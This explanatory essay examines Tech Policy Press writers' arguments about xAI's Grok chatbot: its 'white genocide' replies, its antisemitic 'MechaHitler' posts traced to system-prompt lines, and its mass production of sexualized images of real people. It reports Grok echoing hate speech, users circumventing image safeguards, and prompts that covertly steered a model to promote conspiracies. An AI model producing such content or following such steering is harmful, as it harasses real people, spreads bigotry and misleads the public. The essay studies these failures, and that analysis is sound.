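# Tech Policy Press on Elon Musk, xAI and Grok

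## The publication, the company and the chatbot

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. In 2025 and 2026 its editor, Justin Hendrix, and several outside writers covered Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. The outside writers mostly argued that Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, and the sexualized images of real people it produced the following winter, resulted from decisions at xAI and conditions on X rather than from a malfunction or misbehaving users. The law had not settled at the time who is responsible for an AI system's output, so the argument matters beyond Grok. It is also easier to test than most such arguments, because xAI published Grok's standing instructions and its own account of what went wrong in July.

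### Who publishes and who speaks

Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded the organization and supplied most of its early money, along with small donations from individuals. The MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *Tech Policy Press*, dates the founding to 2020. An earlier version of the project was called Protego Press. Foundations and readers now pay for most of the work. The publication's *About us* page lists its 2025 donors as Reset.tech, the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, the Omidyar Network and the search company DuckDuckGo. MacArthur awarded a two-year grant of $300,000 in 2024 and a three-year grant of $600,000 in 2026, the second as the publication was expanding its work on AI. Tech Policy Press says donors have no part in its editorial decisions.

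Tech Policy Press says it aims to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", rather than presenting itself as a neutral observer. Its areas of concern include the concentration of power, bigotry and violence, and the integrity of elections. Grok falls under at least two of these, because it has repeated racist material and Musk controls both the chatbot and the network it appears on.

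Tech Policy Press labels its pieces by format. Podcast episodes contain interviews with transcripts, and News contains reporting. Under the site's *Contributor guidelines*, an Analysis provides evidence and context on a policy debate, while a Perspective is a signed opinion piece that argues for "what should or shouldn't be happening". Outside contributors are unpaid and submit finished drafts, typically of 800 to 1,500 words, which the editors may reject or edit for accuracy and clarity. The editors accept links to sources but not footnotes or complicated data. This is reasonable for a general readership, though it leaves writers little room to demonstrate technical claims about how a chatbot works.

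Hendrix's own words on Grok come from January 2026. *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), a podcast published on January 4, is his interview with Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI. He mostly asked questions and relayed what Reuters and other outlets had found, although he did remark that X and Musk did not appear to be taking the problem very seriously. Two days later, he and his deputy editor, Ramsha Jahangir, started *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), a running list of official reactions. It covered ten countries and the European Commission, and they kept adding entries until January 16.

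Contributors made the more sweeping claims, all in Perspectives. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities who held a Tech Policy Press fellowship in 2025, wrote two of the pieces. *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* (Salvaggio, 2025) used Grok's July outputs to attack the Trump administration's demand for AI without ideology, and *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) discussed the images. Gabrielle Beacken, a doctoral candidate in journalism at the University of Texas at Austin, and Matthias Becker, a linguist who leads a research project on antisemitism, focused on the July outputs in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X* (Beacken and Becker, 2025). In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026), Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of AI and English at the University of Virginia, argued that Musk can use Grok to manage what people on X take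 to be true.

Tech Policy Press publishes everything it takes from outside writers with a disclaimer that their claims are not Hendrix's, and its author biography *Justin Hendrix* has a similar disclaimer that his opinions are his own. So "epistemic weapon" is Kirschenbaum's phrase, and its appearance on the site is not evidence that Hendrix would use it. The same applies to the legal opinions Pfefferkorn gave on Hendrix's podcast. The editors are responsible for choosing these pieces, but that doesn't mean they agree with them.

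### xAI and its owners

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. "Grok" is hacker slang for understanding something deeply. In March 2025 xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. From then on one company ran both the chatbot and the network where its replies appeared, and Salvaggio bases much of his argument about the images on this fact. xAI also sold Grok outside X. Beacken and Becker note that in July 2025 it launched Grok for Government, a version for US federal agencies.

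Ownership changed again early in 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May to offer shares to the public, listed Musk as chief executive. In July, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the company's new name, and Grok now runs under that name, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). In October, *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (Sharp, 2026) still listed the business among SpaceX's holdings. All the events that the Tech Policy Press writers discuss took place before the renaming, when the company was called xAI, and Musk still heads the business.

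### What happens when a user tags Grok

A person can use Grok much like any other chatbot, on its website, in its app or through a button on an X post that opens a chat window. The answer goes only to that person. X users can also write "@grok" in a post, usually with a question, and Grok replies from its own account in the same thread, where anyone reading can see it. As Kirschenbaum explains, other users can like, answer or repost the reply, and it can appear in the feeds of people who never asked Grok anything.

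Kirschenbaum gives an example from November 2025, when users asked Grok who would win a boxing match between Musk and Mike Tyson. Grok picked Musk, "through grit and ingenuity". The exchange took place on X rather than in a private chat, so screenshots of it and of similar replies circulated, and The Washington Post and The Atlantic covered the episode. Musk said that users had tricked the bot into exaggerating.

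*Grok in the Wild*, a study by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues of public exchanges with Grok between August 15 and November 17, 2025, suggests that this kind of spread is not typical. The researchers sampled 41,735 exchanges, distributed over the hours of the day in proportion to Grok's normal traffic, and checked the replies' view counts after 48 hours. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer. Mei and colleagues also found that Grok answered about 62% of requests, although Kirschenbaum wrote that any post tagging Grok gets an answer. xAI had opened the feature to all X users in early August, with tighter limits for those who do not pay, and it did not disclose the limits.

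The volume is still very large. The researchers counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. At a reply rate of 62%, Grok would have posted about 4.4 million public replies that week. A median of 20 views is also compatible with a small number of replies reaching enormous audiences, and those are the ones that make the news. The sampling period began after the July outputs and ended before the surge of sexualized images, so the figures cover Grok on ordinary days and don't measure how far the worst posts traveled.

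People also ask for different things in public than in private. Mei and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to categorize the exchanges, after checking its labels against those of two human coders. (Agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.) About half of the exchanges were requests for information, 21.7% were fact-checks, 12.8% were requests for opinions or advice, and 12.4% were creative tasks. Fact-checks were more common deep inside a thread, where people were already talking to each other. The researchers describe users there calling on Grok as a "truth arbiter" to settle a dispute, or as an advocate to support one side. They did not find these roles in earlier work on private chatbot use. An error in such a reply can mislead everyone in the thread, and if the reply is about a real person, that person may see it.

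Kirschenbaum sees a further link between Grok and X. In October 2025 Musk wrote that Grok would read every post and watch every video on the network to match users with content. Grok would then help decide what people see, as well as responding to their requests. Kirschenbaum treats this as already under way by January 2026, but his evidence is Musk's October announcement, which set a goal for the following four to six weeks. A description of the working system would be stronger evidence.

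### Training data and the system prompt

The disputes over Grok partly concern its training data, the text and images from which a model learns the patterns it later reproduces. A company selects this data before the public uses the product, and its choices affect what the model produces. OpenAI, for example, filtered pornography out of the data for its image generator DALL-E, as Salvaggio points out. According to Mei and colleagues, xAI gave Grok data from X both during training and for use while composing replies. Posts on X can therefore affect Grok's answers in both ways.

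A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company adds to every user request to steer how a chatbot answers. The instructions are written in ordinary sentences and might set a tone, list subjects to refuse, or tell the model which sources to distrust. The model generates its reply from both the instructions and the user's question. A company can change the system prompt by editing a few lines of text, and the new version then applies to every question from every user. Changing what the model learned in training requires further training, which takes time and computing power.

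In May 2025, the account of a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a shortstop for the Baltimore Orioles, and Grok brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an extermination campaign. For a few hours it did the same with questions on many other subjects. 404 Media later added xAI's explanation to its article *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody had altered the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users were asking the same sort of questions as the day before, so by xAI's account one added instruction was enough to bring "white genocide" into answers about baseball.

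xAI then made Grok's system prompt public, as Michigan Public reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It did not do the same for the training data. Outsiders can thus read Grok's instructions and argue about particular lines, which the Tech Policy Press contributors do, but they can only infer what the model learned from. Beacken and Becker acknowledge that they have no access to the training data, and maintain that they do not need it to see what is going wrong. The published prompt has a limit of its own, since readers depend on xAI to keep the public copy in line with the one in use.

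### Existential risk and the episodes in order

Musk has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity as a whole. This danger is usually called existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. Tech Policy Press does not list it among its areas of concern, and its writers describe more immediate harms from Grok to women whose photographs strangers altered, to Jews, and to public debate on X. A company could in principle handle one kind of risk better than the other, so it is debatable whether xAI's handling of Grok is relevant to Musk's larger warnings, a question that came up in court in 2026.

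The episodes, in order:

- May 14, 2025: Grok inserts "white genocide" into replies on unrelated subjects after an unauthorized change to its system prompt.
- July 8, 2025: Grok posts praise of Hitler and other antisemitic material on X; by July 12, as Willison (2025) recorded, xAI had traced the posts to specific lines in Grok's instructions.
- Late December 2025 to mid-January 2026: Users have Grok make and post sexualized images of real people, some of them children, until X announces new restrictions on January 14.
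- Spring 2026: Musk testifies in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and faces questions about his commitment to AI safety and, briefly, about Grok, as Robertson reported for The Verge.

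## The antisemitic outputs of July 2025 and three explanations of them

### From the July 4 announcement to the deletions

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and asked X users to post "politically incorrect" facts that xAI could train it on. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a PolitiFact review of the chatbot's errors, reports that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

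At 7:01 p.m. Eastern that Sunday, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. One line instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That sentence ended "as long as they are well substantiated", according to Information Age's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade*. Salvaggio leaves out this condition, as do Beacken and Becker.

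Users were already noticing a shift to the right in Grok's answers. Fortune (2025) reported a reply in which Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In another exchange, Grok answered leading questions about Hollywood by linking "subversive" themes in films to Jewish executives. In *No, Grok, No*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz places both exchanges before the worst posts.

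Grok posted the antisemitic outputs on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account with an invented Jewish-sounding name had celebrated the deaths of children in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. When users tagged Grok, it treated the surname as evidence of a pattern among Jews and repeated a catchphrase that neo-Nazis use about Jewish names. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in a later reply it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress from both parties wrote in a letter that Grok had used one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). Other users got Grok to write violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator on X.

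xAI switched off the bot's replies that afternoon. Late the same day it removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, as Ars Technica reported in *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. On Wednesday the company was still deleting posts. The Anti-Defamation League, a group that monitors antisemitism, called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*.

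Nobody has published figures on how often Grok produced these outputs. Most of the evidence is screenshots, and Mowshowitz points out that people were trying to provoke Grok and sharing the worst results. Grok was also inconsistent that day. In one case shown in *MechaHitler*, 80,000 Hours' video reconstruction of the episode, a user baited Grok into praising Hitler, but its follow-up reply condemned Hitler as a genocidal monster.

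### xAI's account of a fault

xAI apologized late on Friday, July 11, and blamed a technical change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it said, an update to code "upstream" of the X bot had added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that developers had retired but not deleted. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the core of the statement, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces all of it, including the eleven instructions that the update added.

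To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system and check whether the behavior stops. It named three lines as responsible:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

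xAI said these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its "core values". The instruction about tone was particularly harmful because it made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

Some evidence supports this. xAI said that no other service running on Grok's models was affected, and Mowshowitz, writing before the statement came out, had seen reports of trouble from the public account but none from the private chat window. If the model itself had turned antisemitic, the private version should have shown it too. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the three lines, because the public bot also replies inside other people's threads and the private one does not. xAI gave no figures from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed.

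The account also doesn't explain where the old instructions came from. An accident could have put them back into use, but somebody at xAI had written them, and xAI did not say who or when. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people, which xAI had blamed, and did not find it.

Musk's explanation put more weight on users. "Grok was too compliant to user prompts," he wrote on July 9, and too eager "to please and be manipulated". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" (a software change that breaks something that used to work) for letting people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Users clearly baited Grok, but xAI found that Grok complied because it had been instructed to match the tone of the thread. Engadget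 also notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

### Salvaggio and the instruction not to shy away

Salvaggio's *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* appeared on July 24, a day after the Trump administration ordered that AI models bought by the government be "truth-seeking" and that companies not intentionally build ideology into them. Salvaggio calls both demands impossible because people choose the data a model learns from, and companies then write their own assumptions into its system prompt. He uses Grok as his example of a system prompt written this way.

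Salvaggio compares the line about political incorrectness to the order "not to think of an elephant". The company may mean only that Grok need not avoid politically incorrect claims, and a person would read the line that way. But because the line puts the idea of making such claims into every request, it acts on the model as an order to make them.

Salvaggio supports this by quoting two lines together as Musk's "top-level instruction", but the lines have different histories. The line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims was in the published prompt from the evening of July 6. The line about not being afraid to offend people never appeared in the published prompt. It was one of the retired instructions the update restored on July 7, and of the two, xAI named only this one as a cause.

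The published line was in force for about 31 hours before the update, and the praise of Hitler came after the update. The line was therefore probably not enough by itself to produce the posts of July 8, although it may have added to the effect of the others. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI put a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers back into use on July 15, so xAI evidently did not think the line too dangerous to use again.

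The published line may also have caused milder trouble. In the Hollywood exchange, Grok defended its claims as "substantiated", the same word the line uses. If that exchange took place before 11 p.m. on July 7, as Mowshowitz's ordering suggests, xAI's account does not cover it. The condition that claims be well substantiated would then have protected nobody, because Grok counted a claim as substantiated if critics had made it.

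The New York Times tested the effect of xAI's prompts more directly. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under the company's system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. So a few sentences can change Grok's politics, as Salvaggio argues, but they cannot control them precisely. About a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

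Other writers doubted that a prompt could produce outputs as extreme as those of July 8. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he suspected that xAI had retrained the model. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read agreed that changing a prompt is generally not enough for "such a total personality change". He suggested that Grok had also learned to imitate Musk, and pointed to a reply about Jeffrey Epstein that Grok wrote in the first person as if it were Musk. xAI's statement partly answers these doubts, because Grok had more instructions than the public could see. The company also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", but outsiders cannot check that claim, and 80,000 Hours found some evidence that xAI had quietly switched the bot to the newer Grok 4 before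 that model's official launch on July 9.

### Beacken and Becker on the platform

Beacken and Becker, writing on July 28, reject the idea that the outputs were random glitches and call them "engineered, not emergent". They argue that X tolerates hate speech and often rewards it with a larger audience. Since buying the network, Musk has let banned extremists return, and in November 2023 he replied "You have said the actual truth" to a post accusing Jewish groups of working against white people. Beacken and Becker say that Grok learns from such material, on X and elsewhere online, and that xAI designed it to fit in on X, where fitting in "increasingly means parroting conspiracies".

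Musk's own posts provide some support for the first premise, but Beacken and Becker give no figures for how much hate speech X hosts or promotes. They infer the second premise, since they have not seen the training data. Their conclusion that xAI engineered the behavior rests on the published system prompt, the same evidence that Salvaggio uses. But if Grok picked up antisemitism from millions of posts, xAI need not have intended it, and "emergent" would be a fair description. "Engineered" better describes xAI's choices to train Grok on X, place it in X's threads and tell it to be provocative. It does not fit the praise of Hitler, which xAI tried to stop and publicly apologized for.

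Timing also counts against the platform as a complete explanation. X was much the same on July 6 as on July 8, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden change. The private version of Grok is a second difficulty. xAI described the underlying model as unaffected, and the same training did not produce the same outbreak there.

The platform can still explain why the instructions led to antisemitic posts. An instruction to reflect the tone of a thread does little harm when people are discussing baseball but a great deal when they are trading slurs. xAI conceded this when it said that the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. That statement is the best evidence for Beacken and Becker's view, but they do not use it. It also places X's influence at the time Grok replies rather than in training, so people can observe it without access to the training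 data.

Grok could pick up its own earlier posts in the same way. On July 15, xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). 80,000 Hours' video suggests that a similar loop may have occurred on July 8, with Grok finding screenshots of its own worst replies as they spread, but xAI has not disclosed how the bot searched X that day.

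### The "white genocide" replies as a comparison

The "white genocide" replies of May 2025 are better evidence of how strongly instructions affect Grok, though Beacken and Becker treat them as an earlier result of the same conditions. Grok brought up South Africa in threads about Medicaid, the new pope and the renaming of HBO Max. Nobody in those threads had mentioned it, so Grok could not have been echoing them.

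*Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in Talking Points Memo, describes a simple experiment. Independent researchers put a short text before ordinary prompts, telling the model to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite an anti-apartheid chant. The replies resembled Grok's. The experiment shows that an added instruction is enough to produce the effect, but it can't establish what wording somebody at xAI used, which the company did not release.

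xAI said that whoever made the "unauthorized modification" in May had got around its review process, and it did not name the person. Besides publishing its prompts, it promised a review that employees could not bypass and staff watching Grok's answers around the clock, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Less than two months later, retired instructions reached the live bot and stayed there for 16 hours. xAI says it noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8, yet it did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m.

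Earlier, in February, users had found an instruction directing Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, attributed it to an employee who had not asked for approval. Each explanation may be true, but together they mean that xAI repeatedly failed to control the text steering its chatbot. In their July letter, the members of Congress asked Musk what testing xAI does before an update and which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

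### Do such outputs change what people believe?

Kirschenbaum also considers what Grok can do to the public. He calls it an "epistemic weapon", a term he takes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who used it for practices such as lying and gaslighting. He describes Grok as "an intentional instrument" for shaping a "consensus reality" on X, where users appeal to Grok to settle what is true. Even an answer that most readers reject takes up space in a thread and attracts attention, and it may end up in the training data of a later model. Kirschenbaum thinks Musk's political views make this uniquely dangerous.

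One of Kirschenbaum's examples is the shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia. For several hours, Grok misidentified Ahmed al-Ahmed, the Muslim man who had disarmed an attacker, as Edward Crabtree. This was a serious error, but Kirschenbaum offers no evidence that xAI intended it, and a chatbot that relies on live posts could make the same mistake by repeating a rumor. The Times test better supports the claim of intent, because xAI changed the prompts after Musk complained about particular answers.

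Two months before Kirschenbaum's piece, Tech Policy Press published a more skeptical view of Musk's influence. *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, but it Might Divide Us More* (Flores, 2025) discusses the AI-written encyclopedia that Musk launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Flores, a philosopher who studies how people revise their beliefs, argues that the encyclopedia is unlikely to mislead the general public. Fake news sites make up about 0.1% of the average American's media diet once television is counted, and much of the exposure is among a fringe who seek them out. People also judge a source by what they already believe, so those who distrust Musk will distrust his encyclopedia. Flores worries instead that it will give committed believers new ways to justify their views, at a time when they have allies in the US government.

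The argument about exposure applies only partly to Grok. People have to visit Grokipedia to read it, but a Grok reply can appear in a thread they are reading for other reasons. Still, most replies have few readers. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that the answers rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. About 77% of users in the sample had called on Grok only once. The data end before July, when screenshots spread a few replies much more widely.

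The argument about resistance is weaker. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot. In the study that used a standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 814 participants, the researchers secretly instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts was not statistically significant, so the model was about as effective at misleading undecided people as at informing them.

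That result supports Kirschenbaum more than Flores, with limits. The participants held a full conversation with a model that was trying to persuade them, which is a much stronger treatment than a short reply in a feed. A second conversation correcting the false claims also brought belief below where it had started. When Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to about 4.6 points. A company's system prompt can therefore affect how far its chatbot misleads people, as well as what it says.

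Beacken and Becker make a different claim about harm, that chatbots repeating antisemitic tropes widen what people consider acceptable to say. This could happen without anyone changing their mind about Jews. Costello and colleagues come closest to testing this with a task in which participants wrote mock social media posts after talking with a chatbot. A chatbot that argued for a conspiracy had little effect on what people wrote, while one that argued against it improved their posts considerably. But the participants had just spoken with the chatbot themselves, and Beacken and Becker are concerned with everyone else who sees such language repeated on X.

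## Who is responsible for the images Grok made of real people

xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes. Anyone on X could then tag Grok under another person's photograph and ask for a sexualized version, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. In January the company limited the tool on X to paying users. On January 14 X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

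### How many images there were

In one ten-minute period on X, Reuters journalists counted 102 requests for Grok to edit photographs of people to put them in bikinis. Hendrix said on his podcast that Grok complied with about one in five.

Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), examined Grok's posts over 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and identified about 6,700 images an hour that undressed someone or were sexually suggestive. The other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

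The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8, and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which scales up to about three million. The Center also found 101 sexualized images in the sample that appeared to show children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

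The New York Times (2026) separately analyzed 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. The newspaper concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The North Carolina Department of Justice later quoted the 41% figure.

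These numbers measure different things. Reuters' tally works out to roughly 120 completed edits an hour, a small fraction of Oh's figure, but Reuters looked for one kind of request in one short window. The larger figures are also not counts of victims, because a sexualized image may not show a real person, or may show one who didn't object. The shares are more reliable than the totals, because the Times and the Center separately found that sexualized images made up a large part of what Grok posted.

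The figure for children needs the most care. It rests on only 101 cases in the sample, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, a Tech Policy Press Perspective, restates the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was looser than that legal term. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the possible child exploitation cases it had reviewed so far did not meet the legal threshold, according to the tracker by Hendrix and Jahangir.

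### The case for blaming users

X's Safety team announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, also said that responsibility lay with users rather than with X. The Irish Examiner called this a break with the rest of his government. The company still held users responsible in November 2026, saying that people who tried to make such images had deliberately violated its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

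Users bear responsibility because they chose the photographs and made the requests. They often did so under their own account names, which surprised Riana Pfefferkorn, Hendrix's guest. X suspended some of them and deleted more than 600 accounts after a warning from the Indian government. But punishing users does not clear the company of responsibility. Malaysia's regulator said it would investigate individual users and also announced legal action against X and xAI.

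X's rule also covered only illegal content. Many of the images showed adults in swimwear or very little clothing, and such images may be lawful in many places even if the person shown objects. The claim about circumvention fits part of the evidence, since Virginia itself alleges that users shared ways to get around Grok's limits, but it doesn't fit the simple public requests that Grok fulfilled in early January, before X announced a rule against such edits.

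On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two young girls and called it "a failure in safeguards". A user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology, so the post is not reliable evidence of what xAI knew or was doing.

### Salvaggio's four points of control

Salvaggio argued on January 7 that a user's request is only one of several things that determine an image, and that the company decides most of the others. He was responding to a statement from X that he said implied Grok is a neutral tool. He identified four points at which the company makes these decisions.

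The first is data curation, in which the company chooses which pictures the model learns from, as OpenAI did for DALL-E. Salvaggio concedes that the results may be imperfect, and he offers no evidence about what xAI included or left out.

xAI instructed Grok, in its published system prompt, that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Salvaggio thinks this could make the model less likely to apply its rules against child abuse material, and that naming the words may draw the model toward them, as with the elephant in his July article. The instruction is true, since a 19-year-old is a teenager, and Salvaggio cites no test of its effect on images. It also has little to do with adults, who appear in most of the images. Hendrix brought up a broader instruction, reported by The Atlantic, that placed no restrictions on "fictional" adult sexual content with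 dark or violent themes. That instruction should not have applied to photographs of real women either, because they are not fictional.

Salvaggio calls the third point "shadow prompting". In many systems, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it, adding detail or removing what the company forbids. The user never sees the new version. A company could use this step to remove a sexual instruction or block the request. Salvaggio describes the practice in general and does not show how Grok handled requests.

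His best evidence is that Grok already labeled some images as unsafe for work and hid them behind a click, so xAI could detect at least some sexual images. Recognition software can inspect a generated image before anyone sees it. xAI could therefore have blocked the images it detected, but it chose to post them with a warning.

A filter can detect nudity, but it can't tell whether the person shown consented to the image. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, point out that companies usually rely on reports to learn that an image of an adult is nonconsensual. This is less of a problem when someone asks for an edit. Grok had both the original photograph and the request, so it could have refused to undress anyone in a photograph, whether or not they had consented. X announced roughly this rule on January 14.

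Finally, the company published the images. Grok posted them on a social network, whereas Photoshop leaves an altered picture with the person who made it. DiResta and Szóka add that users could have Grok place an image in a woman's replies, so she was harassed again with each notification. xAI could have stopped this part of the harm by switching off public image replies, which required no advance in detection.

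### Whether control is enough for blame

Salvaggio shows that xAI had several ways to influence the images. To blame xAI fairly, a critic must also show that the company knew or should have known of the danger and had a practical way to reduce it. Otherwise, every AI company would be to blame for every harmful output that got past a reasonable filter.

There is evidence that xAI knew about the problem and that it could have acted. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that Business Insider had spoken months earlier to about a dozen xAI workers who had seen users request AI-made child sexual abuse material. By January 5, the Indian government and the British regulator Ofcom had both contacted X about the images. DiResta and Szóka compare xAI with Google, which switched off image generation in Gemini after it produced historically absurd pictures of Nazis. xAI kept its tool running and began charging for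 it. After X introduced restrictions, 35 state attorneys general wrote that the number of sexualized images appeared to have fallen.

The case against xAI is strongest for the days between the first official complaints and January 14, when the company knew about the problem and had a partial remedy. For December, the case depends more on what xAI should have foreseen. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which suggests that xAI was poorly prepared to foresee problems.

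Salvaggio goes further, writing that the system's "purpose seems clear" because it was allowed to undress people. Allowing this is evidence of indifference or a commercial choice, but it does not establish that xAI wanted users to harass women. The weaker conclusion, that the company shares responsibility, is better supported, including by the company's later defense. In November 2026 it said that its classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterward. A company that checks both is not supplying a neutral tool, though xAI did not say when these checks began.

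### Hendrix's interview and US law

Hendrix based his own criticism of Musk's attitude on xAI's automatic reply to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies", and on the laughing emojis Musk had reportedly posted under some of the images. His written introduction was more cautious and called the matter "an open question". The reply and the emojis concern public tone and don't show what xAI's engineers were doing.

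Section 230 is a US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Pfefferkorn explained that it does not protect them from federal criminal law, and that turning a photograph of an identifiable child into sexual abuse material has been a federal crime for about 30 years. Appeals courts have mostly found that the First Amendment does not protect such images, although it does protect wholly invented images unless they are obscene.

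DiResta and Szóka identify a second limit on Section 230's protection. The law covers content that other people develop, but not content that a company develops even "in part", and they argue that Grok does this when it generates an image. This limit matters more than the criminal exception to a victim who wants to sue, because that exception depends on prosecutors. Salvaggio describes the question as unsettled. Some people want to extend Section 230 to generative AI, but the law's framers disagree.

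Pfefferkorn doubted that federal prosecutors would act. They had rarely used these laws against companies, and the Trump administration had moved many child-exploitation investigators to immigration work.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or undressed images of a real person, genuine or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without that person's consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's report. Platforms had until May 2026 to prepare, so the removal duty did not yet apply when Grok was producing the images.

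Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the act, called the images a clear violation of it. DiResta and Szóka reply that the act cannot solve the problem, because Congress wrote it for sites that host images rather than companies that generate them. A platform must look for identical copies of a reported image, but it need not stop a user from uploading the same photograph and making a different version. The victim also has to find each image before reporting it. Fast removal would still help some people. Silverman reports that, according to Oregon's Department of Justice, nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's study were still public a week or more after researchers identified them.

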